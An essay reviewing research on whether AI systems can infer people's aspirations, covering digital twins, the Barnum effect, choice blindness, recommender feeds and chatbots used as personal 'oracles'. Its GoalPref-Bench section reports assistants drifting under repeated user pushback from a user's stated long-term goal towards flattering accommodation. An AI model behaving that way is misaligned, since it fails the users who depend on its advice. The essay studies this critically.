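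The interview project is still the best evidence that models can learn about individuals, since its twins' predictions beat those based on demographics by nine points. An interview lets people explain what matters to them, which may be more informative than 500 survey answers. But Peng and colleagues point out that nobody outside the project can check how closely the interviews resembled the test questions, because the data are not public. If a woman talks about her church for ten minutes, her twin will predict how often she attends services, but that is little evidence that it could predict her answer to a question about something she never discussed. Testing interview-based twins on the 19 new studies would help settle this.

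These errors also matter for aspirations. Twins were worse at telling people apart on questions where some answers are more respectable than others, and they seemed to favour the respectable answers. They also reported less use of Netflix and TikTok than their humans did. This doesn't show that the twins were describing the people their humans would like to be, because a person's aspirations can differ from what is generally respectable. Twins that understate everyone's viewing also don't identify which people want to watch less.

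### Who gets the better description?

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups, as it did when language models coded interviews with Rohingya refugees. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Each twin had its person's full set of answers, so the people with less accurate twins had not supplied less information.

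*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports a more reassuring result, with performance broadly stable across gender, age group and household stage. The model was given each person's background and pre-2023 answers from the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, and predicted that person's later answers. The two studies can both be right, because a system could be equally accurate for men and women and still do worse for people with little schooling. A company that checked only age and gender would miss the differences that Peng and colleagues found.

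Such a gap is especially troubling when it follows income and education. A wealthy student with a bad digital assistant can pay for a tutor or careers adviser who will ask her what she wants. A student without that money would depend more on the assistant, and on this evidence it would be more likely to misjudge what she wants.

### What models expect people to like

When a model has little evidence about a person, it falls back on general assumptions about people, which can also be wrong. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, tested one such assumption using 1.17 million answers from Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), Quora and Reddit. They sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes, so that answers to obscure questions weren't compared with answers that millions had seen. They then had language models write answers aimed at each level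 of engagement, and scored the human and model answers for explicit reasoning, emotional appeal and memorable expression.

To win more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Real answers with more votes tended to have stronger emotion and more striking expression, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. A simple program trained on the models' answers to predict popularity could rank other model-written answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95, but on real answers its correlation was −0.07. Language models that judged the real answers directly did little better. None of the four models tested correctly picked the most popular of four answers more than 16 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

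These results concern engagement, not aspiration. The student may vote for a joke about sorting algorithms and still be glad a week later that she read the dull explanation below it. A model that predicts she will prefer the explanation would get her vote wrong, though it might match her goal. That match would be luck, because the model makes the same prediction for everyone.

Zhang and colleagues showed 100 people pairs of answers and asked which they would rather like or endorse. They chose the models' unedited answers over real ones in 60 per cent of pairs, even though they could usually tell which answer a person had written. The annotators had to consider both answers, whereas a reader on Reddit can vote for the first one that makes her laugh. The models' inferences about readers may therefore be less mistaken than the votes suggest, at least for readers asked to stop and compare.

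## Does a person's agreement show that an inference is right?

Researchers usually check whether a model has understood someone by asking that person, since people seem best placed to say what they hope for. Zhao's participants rated insights about themselves, and Shaikh's judged statements about their own habits. But people also agree with descriptions that have nothing to do with them, so a high rating means little until we know how they would have rated a wrong description.

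### One sketch for the whole class

In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and a week later handed each of them a written sketch of their personality. The students rated how well the sketch described them, from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3. They had all received the same thirteen statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book sold at newsstands. The sketch told them, for example, that they were critical of themselves, and sociable at some times but reserved at others.

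Much of the sketch was true of the students, since most people criticise themselves and are more sociable on some days than others. But because of the Barnum effect, they thought that it described them in particular. A person's agreement can therefore show that a statement is true of her without showing that its author knows anything about her.

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) reports a similar experiment with predictions that supposedly came from an AI model. The 238 participants gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played an investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. They then read three predictions about how they would invest in future. Lee had prepared all the predictions beforehand, but the participants believed they came from astrology, their personality profile and an AI analysis of their play. Half the participants read that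 they would invest rationally and do better than average, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse. Apart from an opening reference to the Moon or "digital whispers", the three sources gave much the same prediction.

Participants rated the predictions from 1 to 7. These are the averages across all three sources:

| How participants rated the prediction | Flattering | Unflattering |
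|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personal to them | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliable | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Useful | 4.34 | 3.61 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people tended to accept the flattering predictions and mildly reject the unflattering ones, although neither contained any information about them. Flattery also made predictions seem about a point and a half more personal. The supposed source made less difference. Participants rated the AI and personality predictions about equally valid, and the astrological ones 0.66 points lower.

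Lee found no sign that people who did better on reasoning puzzles, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were more sceptical. People who believed more strongly in the paranormal also found the AI predictions more valid. But nobody received a real prediction, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rated an accurate one higher. The participants also had some reason to trust what they read, because they had just supplied the data for a genuine analysis.

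Lee's results are still a reason to be careful with average ratings. Converted to a scale from 1 to 7, the accuracy ratings of Zhao's latticed insights average 5.3, not far above the 4.9 for Lee's flattering inventions. The two studies asked different people different questions, and some of Zhao's insights were far from flattering, which makes their score more impressive. But we can't tell how much more impressive without also asking Zhao's participants to rate insights about other people.

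Some people in China ask for descriptions of this kind by giving chatbots their birth dates and having them act as fortune-tellers. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,045 social media posts about the practice and found that 61 per cent were positive and 6 per cent negative. The positive posts often praised the accuracy of the predictions or joked that chatbots would replace human fortune-tellers. People are more likely to post about a strikingly accurate prediction than a wrong one, so the posts exaggerate how often users are impressed. Lin and colleagues also interviewed 20 users and found that the predictions rarely changed their decisions and served more as emotional support, though some users had slightly adjusted their behaviour. People can evidently enjoy a description and call it accurate without relying on it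 much.

### Answers built to be wrong

A better test deliberately includes some wrong descriptions. Yun and colleagues did this in another part of their study, in which a model answered five questions for each of the 20 participants. Two questions were the same for everyone, one on what the wealthy owe society and one on whether society depends more on community or on individual freedom. The participants supplied the other three, which were questions they would ask a possible new friend, such as "What does love mean to you?"

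For each question they read four unlabelled answers and rated how much each was like them, on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the average ratings to percentages:

Score = (average rating − 1)/5 × 100

| What the model used | Wealth | Community | Own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| The person's survey values | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
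| Random values | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Values opposite to the person's | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

Answers based on random values, which described nobody, still scored 51 per cent, so a score of 77 per cent doesn't mean that 77 per cent of the content was right. Some participants gave the random answers middling ratings because they were nice, or general enough to suit any values, much like Forer's sketch. The gap of 26 percentage points, or 1.3 points on the original scale, is more informative because it shows that something in the chats made the answers more like the participants. They didn't know which answer was which, so they can't have favoured one for its label.

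Participants may have been responding to something other than their values. The ratings covered both what an answer said and how it sounded, and one woman recognised her "exact words" in hers. Another participant's answer felt personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights. But the model wrote the survey-based answers from 19 numbers and no chats, so it had no voice or life story to copy, and those answers still scored 73 per cent. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from what the answers said.

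It's harder to tell how much of the gap came from knowing the individual. Random values are easy to beat because real people's values aren't random. In an example the researchers published, the answer based on random values said that money was a way to have fun and that the rich could do as they liked with it. The answers based on the participant's chats and survey both said that the rich should help others. Many people in their twenties would agree with that, so a model could do well on the question by giving the same answer for everyone.

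A stronger control would have been to have the model answer with the values of another participant of about the same age. If those answers had scored 70 per cent, 19 of the 26 points would have come from sounding like a typical participant, and only 7 from knowing this one. If they had scored 51 per cent, all 26 points would have come from knowing this participant. The answers would need to keep the original participant's style and leave out the other person's life story. Otherwise, a keen climber would reject an answer that mentioned a fear of heights, whatever values it expressed.

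Even a well-controlled rating can be hard to interpret. One participant, a doctoral student, gave a 6 both to an answer based on his chats and to the answer meant to be its opposite. He said the two did not contradict each other, and he may well have agreed with parts of both. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values.

### "Wait, this one is really true"

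The same doctoral student was the man who rated national security 5 out of 6 while the model, answering as him, gave it a 2. The model explained that national security was "not really something I think about". When he read the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

Yun and colleagues regard this as a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine over one's own judgement. The model's only evidence was that he had never raised the subject. People seldom think about things they value and already have, as a healthy person seldom thinks about health. He could therefore accept that he didn't think about national security and still rate it 5 without contradicting himself. This may have been harder for him to notice because the model wrote its reasons in the first person, so a doubt about him read as if he had written it.

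But he may also have had some insight. Elsewhere in the interview he said that he had talked himself into his doctorate, and that a wish to be rich "kind of leaks through" in his chats. The model had his remarks about wealth to work from, so he could check whether it had understood them, but it had no remarks of his about national security that he could check in the same way.

Another man also rated national security 5, and the model gave the same rating based on his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans to study law. He was impressed that it had reached a fair conclusion from things he would have considered unrelated. This looks more like insight, because the evidence has some bearing on the conclusion. But we don't know whether he would have rejected an equally neat explanation for a rating of 2.

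A third participant's response is more relevant to aspirations. She rated caring for nature 5, and the model gave it 2. She decided that the model was partly right: "I do care for nature a lot ... but I'm not doing much to contribute". She kept the value and noticed that her conduct fell short of it. If she had lowered her rating to 2, the system would have had a better record of her behaviour but would have lost the record of what she cared about. If a model persuades people to describe themselves as they behave, it will become more accurate by its own measure, but the data will no longer include their aspirations.

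Some participants changed their minds because the explanation showed them they had misread a question. So a change of mind isn't always a sign of bias, and someone who says "that's so true" hasn't always learned something true about themselves. Yun and colleagues suggest that a system should ask people what they think before showing them its conclusion, and give reasons against that conclusion as well as for it. Asking first would at least preserve a record of what the doctoral student believed before he read the explanation.

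### Defending a choice one didn't make

When the student agrees with an inference, a system might ask her why it is true of her. Experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness suggest that even good reasons may not be better evidence than a number on a scale.

In the first of these, participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the woman they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen picture and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other picture instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87 per cent of these swaps at the time. Some participants explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

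People can lose track of their moral opinions in the same way. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had people fill in a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, then secretly reversed some of their answers. Sixty-nine per cent of the participants missed at least one of two reversals. Many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had just expressed.

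Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with text written by AI. Fifty people read pairs of chatbot answers, chose the one they preferred and explained why. Four times per person, the page asking for the explanation showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9 per cent of these 200 swaps. In one case, a participant had to choose between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, and preferred the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which confused Lucifer with the planet itself, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

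These results probably exaggerate how easily people could be misled about their own lives. Wu's participants had no stake in the answers and couldn't see the two versions side by side when they explained their choice. Some may have noticed a swap and not bothered to object. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils that some detect swaps without reporting them. People also notice more swaps when they have opinions about the subject. Wu reports that in earlier work people caught between a third and a half of reversals of their moral and political attitudes, compared with 13 per cent of swapped faces. If a system told a woman that she wanted to leave her husband and she didn't, she would presumably object at once.

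The student's case is less clear. If a system told her that she wanted to do research because she loved discovering things, she could probably find two examples from the past month. She might find two equally good ones if it told her that she wanted to do research to impress her professor. Her examples would show that each explanation was possible, but not which one was true.

A false description may also become true once a person accepts it. Wu describes experiments in which people went on to favour the faces that the experimenter had wrongly told them they preferred, and in which reversed political attitudes changed how people intended to vote. If the student accepts that she loves discovery, she may start looking for chances to discover things. If asked again a month later, she would then confirm the inference even if it had been wrong at the start.

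### What if there is nothing to find?

All of this assumes that people have settled aims and sometimes misreport them. Several economists, psychologists and philosophers doubt even that.

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets. One bet might offer an excellent chance of winning $4, and the other about a 30 per cent chance of winning $16. People often chose the safer bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, many of the same people named a higher price for the riskier bet. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they name a price. Neither answer is clearly the real preference, and Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences as they answer.

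People construct only some of their preferences when asked. Everyone would rather win $16 than $4 at the same odds, however a researcher asks. Construction matters most when a question is unfamiliar and the options are good in different ways, as when a student is choosing between research and journalism. An interview about her hopes might lead her to say research, while a record of her happiest evenings might point to journalism. If she had no settled preference beforehand, the two methods could disagree even if both worked perfectly.

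The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the common reply that such inconsistencies are mistakes a clever enough system could correct for. They argue that much of behavioural economics imagines a rational agent with consistent preferences inside each person, hidden by psychological errors. On this view, the economist's job is to remove the errors and recover what the inner agent wants. The deliberate self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues is much like this inner agent.

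Suppose a customer in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front, and fruit when the fruit is. To correct her, somebody has to say which choice was a mistake, but she may have known everything relevant and made no error of logic on either day. Even perfect reasoning wouldn't tell her which to want, so there is no reason to expect that removing her errors would leave her with consistent preferences. If the student is like this customer, a better model can't recover her true ranking of research and journalism, because she has none. The model could still confidently describe one, and she might then adopt it.

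Agnes Callard raises a different difficulty in her book *Aspiration* (2018). One of her examples is someone who takes a music class to learn to love classical music. He finds the music rather dull now, so he can't be acting on a full appreciation of it, but he wants more than a good grade. He takes the class because of the music's value, which he grasps only dimly and expects to understand better later. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning they anticipate an understanding the person doesn't yet have.

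She contrasts aspiration with ambition. An ambitious person who wants to be rich already understands well enough what is good about money. An aspirant judges herself by the standards of the person she hopes to become, who will understand the value of what she is pursuing better than she does now. So when the computer science student agrees that she wants to find algorithms beautiful, she may agree only because she likes how the phrase sounds. This doesn't entitle a model to overrule her, since it has no access to her future self either.

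Callard is more hopeful than the economists, because on her account there is something worth understanding, even though the aspirant hasn't reached it yet.

### Treating an inference as a proposal

People help one another with aspirations despite all this. A teacher who tells a student "I think you'd like research" is making a suggestion based on something the teacher has noticed, not claiming to have found a preference stored in the student's head. The student can then spend a summer in a laboratory and find out whether she likes it. A model could also offer its inferences as suggestions. A person's initial agreement would then count for little, and the test would be whether she still stands behind the aim after acting on it and learning what it involves.

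With this reply, we accept that people construct some of their preferences, and we ask whether those preferences survive experience. The reply also suits Callard's account, because it leaves the verdict to someone who understands the value better. Yun and colleagues similarly recommend that systems present a person's current patterns as starting points, not fixed destinations. Otherwise a profile that a system built during a student's week of exam stress might shape how she sees herself for years.

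Later endorsement is a useful test only if it sometimes differs from first impressions. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this for chatbot replies in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. They built a browser extension, BITE, which eight people used for two weeks during their ordinary work with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation concerned one of nine topics, such as homework, shopping or travel, a pop-up asked the user to rate the reply on five-point scales. If the user later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, the extension displayed the old exchange and asked for the user's opinion again.

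The extension recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. The ratings often changed:

| Rating | Changed | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 of 71 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 of 71 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 of 71 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 of 71 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 of 71 | 15 | 0 |

Most of the changes were for the worse, counting a higher harmfulness rating as worse. In interviews, participants said they had tried the advice or checked it elsewhere. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the organisation had repealed it. Others came to think more highly of a reply, including one who raised his ratings after reading several papers on the subject.

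The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only the change in trust was significant (p = 0.045), and with five independent tests there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one would fall below 0.05 by luck. The 29 falls in clarity would have been overwhelming evidence of a change if they were independent, but the test gave p = 0.068. The test gives exactly that figure when only four people change their ratings, all in the same direction, so a few participants probably account for most of the falls. The second pop-up also asked participants whether they would rate the exchange any differently, which invites a change. Nobody rated a reply twice without an email in between, so the study can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of being asked again.

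Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory, and the study concerns the quality of replies, not people's aims. The findings still show that a first rating can be a poor predictor of what someone will think two days later. The wait has to be much longer for aims, because someone can discover within two days that a policy no longer exists, but the student would need more time to discover that research is lonelier than they had imagined.

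Waiting longer creates another problem, because the student will have changed in the meantime. After a year in a laboratory, she will have friends there, some skill and much effort to justify. She might endorse research for those reasons, and she might equally have endorsed journalism after a year at a newspaper. Her endorsement is evidence for the inference only if she would have been less likely to endorse a different aim had the system proposed that instead.

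### Telling insight from suggestion

Researchers could test this with an experiment that uses both people's own aims and strangers' aims, and keeps some of each hidden. Participants would first write down their aims in their own words, so that the system got no credit for discovering what they already knew. The system would then infer several further aims for each person from chats or screen recordings. Researchers would also assign each person aims inferred for someone else of similar age and circumstances. An editor would make all the aims equally specific and flattering, and remove any details that revealed whose they were.

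The researchers would show each participant a random half of both kinds of aim as suggestions and withhold the rest. Three months later they would present the full list and ask which aims the participant endorsed. Suppose that these were the results:

| Share of aims endorsed after three months | Shown at the start | Withheld until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the participant's own records | 80% | 55% |
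| Inferred from someone else's records | 50% | 35% |

The right-hand column measures insight. Nobody had seen the withheld aims, so the system couldn't have suggested them to people. The 20-point difference between 55 and 35 per cent would therefore show that the system had learned something about individuals. The 35 per cent is the Barnum effect, because those are strangers' aims that people accept as their own.

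The bottom row shows the effect of suggestion. Showing people a stranger's aim raised their endorsement of it from 35 to 50 per cent, although the aim had nothing to do with them. In the top row, showing people their own aims raised endorsement by 25 points, 10 more than for strangers' aims. Those 10 points would be evidence for the idea of a good proposal, one that a person adopts because it fits them, when they would not adopt another. A study that only showed people their own aims would report 80 per cent endorsement and could not separate these effects.

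The experiment would have to be much larger than most so far. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the 20-point difference, researchers would need a little under 100 independent judgements in each of the two cells they compare. To detect the extra 10 points, they would need about 700 in each of the four cells. Since people can agree with an inference without committing to anything, researchers could also give participants a small sum to spend on one aim from the list, for example on a course or a musical instrument, and see whose aims they chose.

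Showing people strangers' aims is risky because the experiments on choice blindness suggest that people will adopt some of those aims as their own. Researchers should tell participants beforehand that some suggestions come from other people's records, though this would probably make participants more sceptical of all the suggestions. The aims should also be modest, such as learning to cook or reading more history, rather than leaving a marriage or a career.

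Callard's aspirants would need more than three months to learn to value what they pursue, so the researchers could return after a year to the participants who had acted on an aim. They could then compare those who had pursued their own aim with those who had pursued a stranger's. If both groups were equally glad they had done so, that would suggest that people come to value whatever they work at, and they could later endorse an aim that a system had inferred wrongly.

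## Do feeds and assistants serve the goals they infer?

Suppose a system has correctly inferred that the computer science student wants to master her subject, and she has confirmed it. She asks for a finished sorting program at eleven at night, with the assignment due in the morning. Inferring her goal correctly doesn't settle whether the system should write the program or insist on teaching her to write it.

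Somebody has to decide when the goal should override the request. The student could decide on the spot, or she could have told the assistant the previous Sunday not to do her assignments, whatever she might say later. If she left no such instruction, the developer decides through a general policy and the training that shapes each reply. In a feed, the platform decides by setting a numerical weight for each sign of what a user wants.

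### Turning a request into a ranking

In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) propose letting users influence a feed by describing in words what they want to see. Two of the researchers, Micah Carroll and Smitha Milli, had worked on the Twitter experiment that re-ranked about twenty tweets per person by stated preference. The new method applies a request to a platform's whole catalogue, so it can find items that the engagement algorithm would never have selected.

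An ordinary recommender system scores each item by adding up weighted predictions of what the user will do:

Ordinary score = w₁ × (chance of a like) + w₂ × (chance of a comment) + …

CTRL-Rec adds a term for the request:

New score = ordinary score + w × (how well the item suits the request)

Platforms usually set such weights by showing different versions to different users and comparing the results. If a platform judged the results by engagement, it would give weight to requests only as long as following them kept people watching. Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set the weight w themselves.

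The last term is the hard one to calculate. A language model could read the request and rate every item against it, but a platform with a billion items would need a billion ratings for each request. The researchers avoided this by doing most of the work in advance, using films:

1. A language model wrote requests that users of MovieLens, a large collection of film ratings, might plausibly make. One of its ten categories was aspirational requests for personal growth.
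2. A second model rated how well randomly chosen films suited the requests, which produced 220,000 examples.
3. The researchers trained a pair of models to reproduce these ratings. One turns a user's request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results gives the estimated rating. For example, a request of (0.9, 0.1) and a film of (0.8, 0.3) give 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75.
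4. The system stores the lists for all the films, so a new request requires only one new list and some quick multiplication.

The researchers ranked films once by request and once by past behaviour, then combined each film's two positions, which worked better in their experiments than adding the raw scores. They set w, the weight on the request ranking, at 0.995. If the two weights add up to 1, as this setting suggests, one place in the request ranking counted as much as 199 places in the behaviour ranking. With about 87,000 films, past behaviour could still affect the order of films that suited the request about equally well.

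Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a website where people rate films, tried two versions of the system for eight minutes each. Both had filters for genre and decade, and one also accepted written requests.

| | With written requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations, from 1 to 7 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences, from 1 to 7 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
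| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% |
| Films already seen | 5% | 15% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" could be due to chance, but the other differences are statistically significant. People liked being able to ask for a mood that no genre captures. One participant began with a detailed request and then made it vaguer because she didn't want to get exactly what she had asked for.

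Carroll and colleagues conclude that written requests didn't reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a modest fall. Pressing "Interested" also doesn't commit anyone to watching the film. Someone who asks for demanding documentaries may mark five of them and then watch a comedy on Friday night, which an eight-minute test can't detect. The participants were mostly film enthusiasts, and the researchers knew some of them personally.

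The method also depends on a language model's ratings of what suits a request. If the student asks for films that will make her more patient, she gets films that resemble those the second model rated highly for such requests, whether or not they have ever made anyone more patient. She can at least look at the list and rephrase her request. The system doesn't infer her aspirations, so she decides what her goal is and when to bring it up, but she has to write it down.

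### Doing without the request

In *Individualized Value Discovery using LLMs for Short Video Recommendation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) use language models to simulate users and infer which of Schwartz's basic values people would perceive in a video. They then add these values to existing programs that recommend videos based on a person's viewing history. This improved the programs' performance in computational tests, and the researchers plan field experiments.

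Researchers usually grade such programs on how well they predict the next item a person will choose. An improvement on this measure shows that values help explain what people watch, but not that people would watch more of what they value.

On most platforms, users who want a different feed have had only cruder tools, such as "See less often" buttons and switches for particular genres. Carroll and colleagues cite research which found that people rarely use such controls and that the controls often don't work. Other researchers have used language models to create custom feeds on Bluesky, a social network. They recommend letting people adjust a feed while they read it, so that building one isn't a separate chore.

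### Advice under pressure

An assistant can do more than a feed to serve a long-term goal, because it can explain why the easy option won't work. But it also has to withstand the user's arguments for the easy option. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios, to test this. In one, a shopper wants to keep to a budget but is looking for reasons to buy something now. In another, someone wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts.

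Kelley and Riedl tested whether an assistant acts on a user's long-term goal when it doesn't have to infer that goal. The assistant's instructions stated the goal and included facts the user didn't know, such as what the goal would really cost. Qwen3 235B played both the assistant and a user who argued for the easy option over ten rounds. A second model judged whether each reply had moved from serving the goal to accommodating the user's preference.

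The replies shifted towards the immediate preference over successive rounds. Giving the assistant a profile of the user's age, circumstances and personality made no significant difference. But the replies shifted much more often when the user argued from personal experience. On a rough reading of the reported statistics, the odds of a shift were then 4.6 times as high as with ordinary pushback. If ordinary pushback succeeded 5 per cent of the time, arguing from personal experience would succeed about 20 per cent of the time. If ordinary pushback succeeded 30 per cent of the time, the figure would be about 66 per cent.

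Moving towards a user's preference doesn't always count against the assistant. If a user says that her knee gave out the last time she tried a gradual training plan, a good adviser should reconsider the plan. The judging model was asked only whether the advice had moved, not whether the user had given a good reason. The assistant's instructions also described why pleasing the user was tempting, including the prospect of better reviews, so an ordinary assistant might keep to its original advice for longer. The same model played both the user and the assistant, and the users' lives were invented.

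Kelley and Riedl got different results in a test where nobody argued with the models. They gave nine models 250 personal questions from Reddit, such as how to avoid regretting a big purchase, with and without a randomly chosen profile of the person asking. Another model then compared the two answers, so 50 per cent would mean the profile made no difference. The answers with a profile were more emotionally supportive in 66 per cent of pairs and more tentative in 70 per cent. But they were more accepting of how the person had framed the problem in only 27 per cent, which means the models questioned that framing more often when they had a profile.

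The researchers attribute this to the model's role, saying that personal details make an adviser more independent and a peer more accommodating. They class the goal scenarios with the peers, although the instructions in those scenarios describe the assistant as designed to help a client reach a goal, which sounds like an adviser. The difference might instead come from the ten rounds of argument. Either way, knowing more about the user didn't reliably protect her goal. A profile unrelated to her problem also changed how models framed it, so a reframing that sounds perceptive may have little to do with her.

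### Asking a model to decide

The shopper in GoalPref-Bench has a goal and wants permission to ignore it. Other people ask a model to supply the goal. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how often people treat models as authorities on personal questions with no agreed answer. They sorted such requests into four tasks, and for each they distinguished a request that hands over the judgement from one that leaves it with the user:

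| Task | Hands the judgement over | Keeps the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I keep procrastinating?" | Contextualizer: "List common reasons for procrastination" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: asks what might make the criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: asks for ways to identify fitness goals |
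| Writing | Ghost-writer: asks for a complete message | Editor: asks for changes to the user's own draft |

Cheng and colleagues call the requests in the middle column oracle use. They had a language model classify public collections of chats and 140,834 messages donated by 52 Americans, some dating back to December 2022. Oracle use made up a steadily growing share of the personal questions in the donated messages up to August 2026, with especially strong growth in requests to make a decision or interpret a situation. Its share of all messages rose from 7.3 to 13.0 per cent, but that trend could be due to chance. The first three months contain only 82 messages from three people, while the last three contain 23,714 from all 52, so part of the change may reflect who was using chatbots.

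Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent kind of request. As a group, they estimated that asking for a decision came fourth, but it was the most common request in their messages. After seeing a report on their use, 23 said they used AI more than they would ideally want, and 19 planned to rely on it less for judgements. Such people have the kind of second-order desire this report is about, and many of them learned from a record of their behaviour that they weren't living up to it.

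The report may have encouraged that reaction. It labelled the two kinds of request "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people like to see themselves in the first. Fifty-one of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate, although human experts and the classifying model often disagreed about individual messages. The researchers didn't check whether anyone later changed their habits.

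The way a model answers also affects what people ask it. In a three-week experiment with 1,015 people, oracle requests made up 5.4 per cent of messages to a chatbot that habitually agreed with the user, 5.5 per cent to one that habitually challenged the user, and 4.4 per cent to a balanced one. The differences are small, but the chatbots' behaviour probably caused them, because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random.

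### What immediate ratings reward

Developers can get models to leave more of the judgement to the user. Cheng and colleagues found that models were less likely to give a verdict when a note said the user wanted to figure things out for herself. When models had to decide for themselves whether the user's goal was a fast answer, learning or self-discovery, three commercial models chose the fast answer in 49 to 58 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 8 per cent for four small open models.

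Having models think about long-term goals in general didn't help. The researchers told models to list the user's three most plausible long-term goals before replying, and the answers contained about as many verdicts as before. This makes sense because a model could correctly infer that the student wants a research career and serve that goal by telling her to take the laboratory job, but it would still be making the decision for her.

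The researchers also retrained the four small models on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer left the judgement to the user. They then recruited 200 people to compare the retrained models' answers with the usual ones, and counted 198 of them in the results. Each person saw ten pairs. When asked simply which answer they would prefer, people chose the retrained model's answer 46 per cent of the time. A separate group, asked which answer they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves, chose it 53 per cent of the time.

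The 53 per cent is only just distinguishable from an even split (p = 0.048), and the test treats the judgements as independent although each person made ten. The seven-point gap between the groups is firmer evidence that the question people were asked affects their choices. Even though the second question almost describes what the researchers had trained the models to do, 47 per cent of the choices still went to the usual answer. This may be because some people reason better with a definite opinion to argue against, or because the small models wrote poor alternatives.

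Even a narrow majority matters when developers train a model on people's choices. In a common method, they fit a reward to each answer so that

Chance that people choose answer A over answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If people choose the alternative answer 46 per cent of the time, its reward is 0.16 lower than the usual answer's. If they choose it 53 per cent of the time, its reward is 0.12 higher. A model trained only to maximise reward would always give the usual answer in the first case and always give the alternative in the second, although people were almost evenly divided in both. In practice, developers limit how far this training can move a model, but it still pushes the model in opposite directions depending on which question people answered.

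Cheng and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which decisive answers earn good ratings, training makes models more decisive, and people bring them more decisions. They have evidence for several of the links but haven't observed the whole loop. Simply replacing one question with the other wouldn't fix this, because someone who wants to know whether to bring an umbrella doesn't need self-discovery. Developers would need ratings that take account of what the person was trying to do, and they would need to collect some of them well after the conversation. In the small study that asked people to rate chatbot replies again after about two days, most of the ratings that changed went down.

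### What the developers have written

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents about how their models should treat users' goals. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (21 January 2026) distinguishes helpfulness from pleasing the user and from naive instruction-following. Anthropic wants Claude's help to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", and accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. It also wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

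These two aims conflict in the student's request. Her deep interest is in learning to program, but she is an intelligent adult who has decided to hand in a program she didn't write. Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating a model's judgement to giving it strict rules, so the document leaves much of the balancing to Claude.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on leaving decisions to the user. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its post about the February 2025 version of its rules, says that models should help users "make their own best decisions". They should work to understand a user's goals and give critical feedback, but avoid steering the user with an agenda. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains a rule that models should aim to benefit users, not to raise revenue or keep users on the site when that does them no good. To apply this rule, someone still has to decide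 which of the student's hours with a chatbot are doing her good.

Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude might not always live up to the ideals in its constitution. OpenAI likewise says in the 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect the text.

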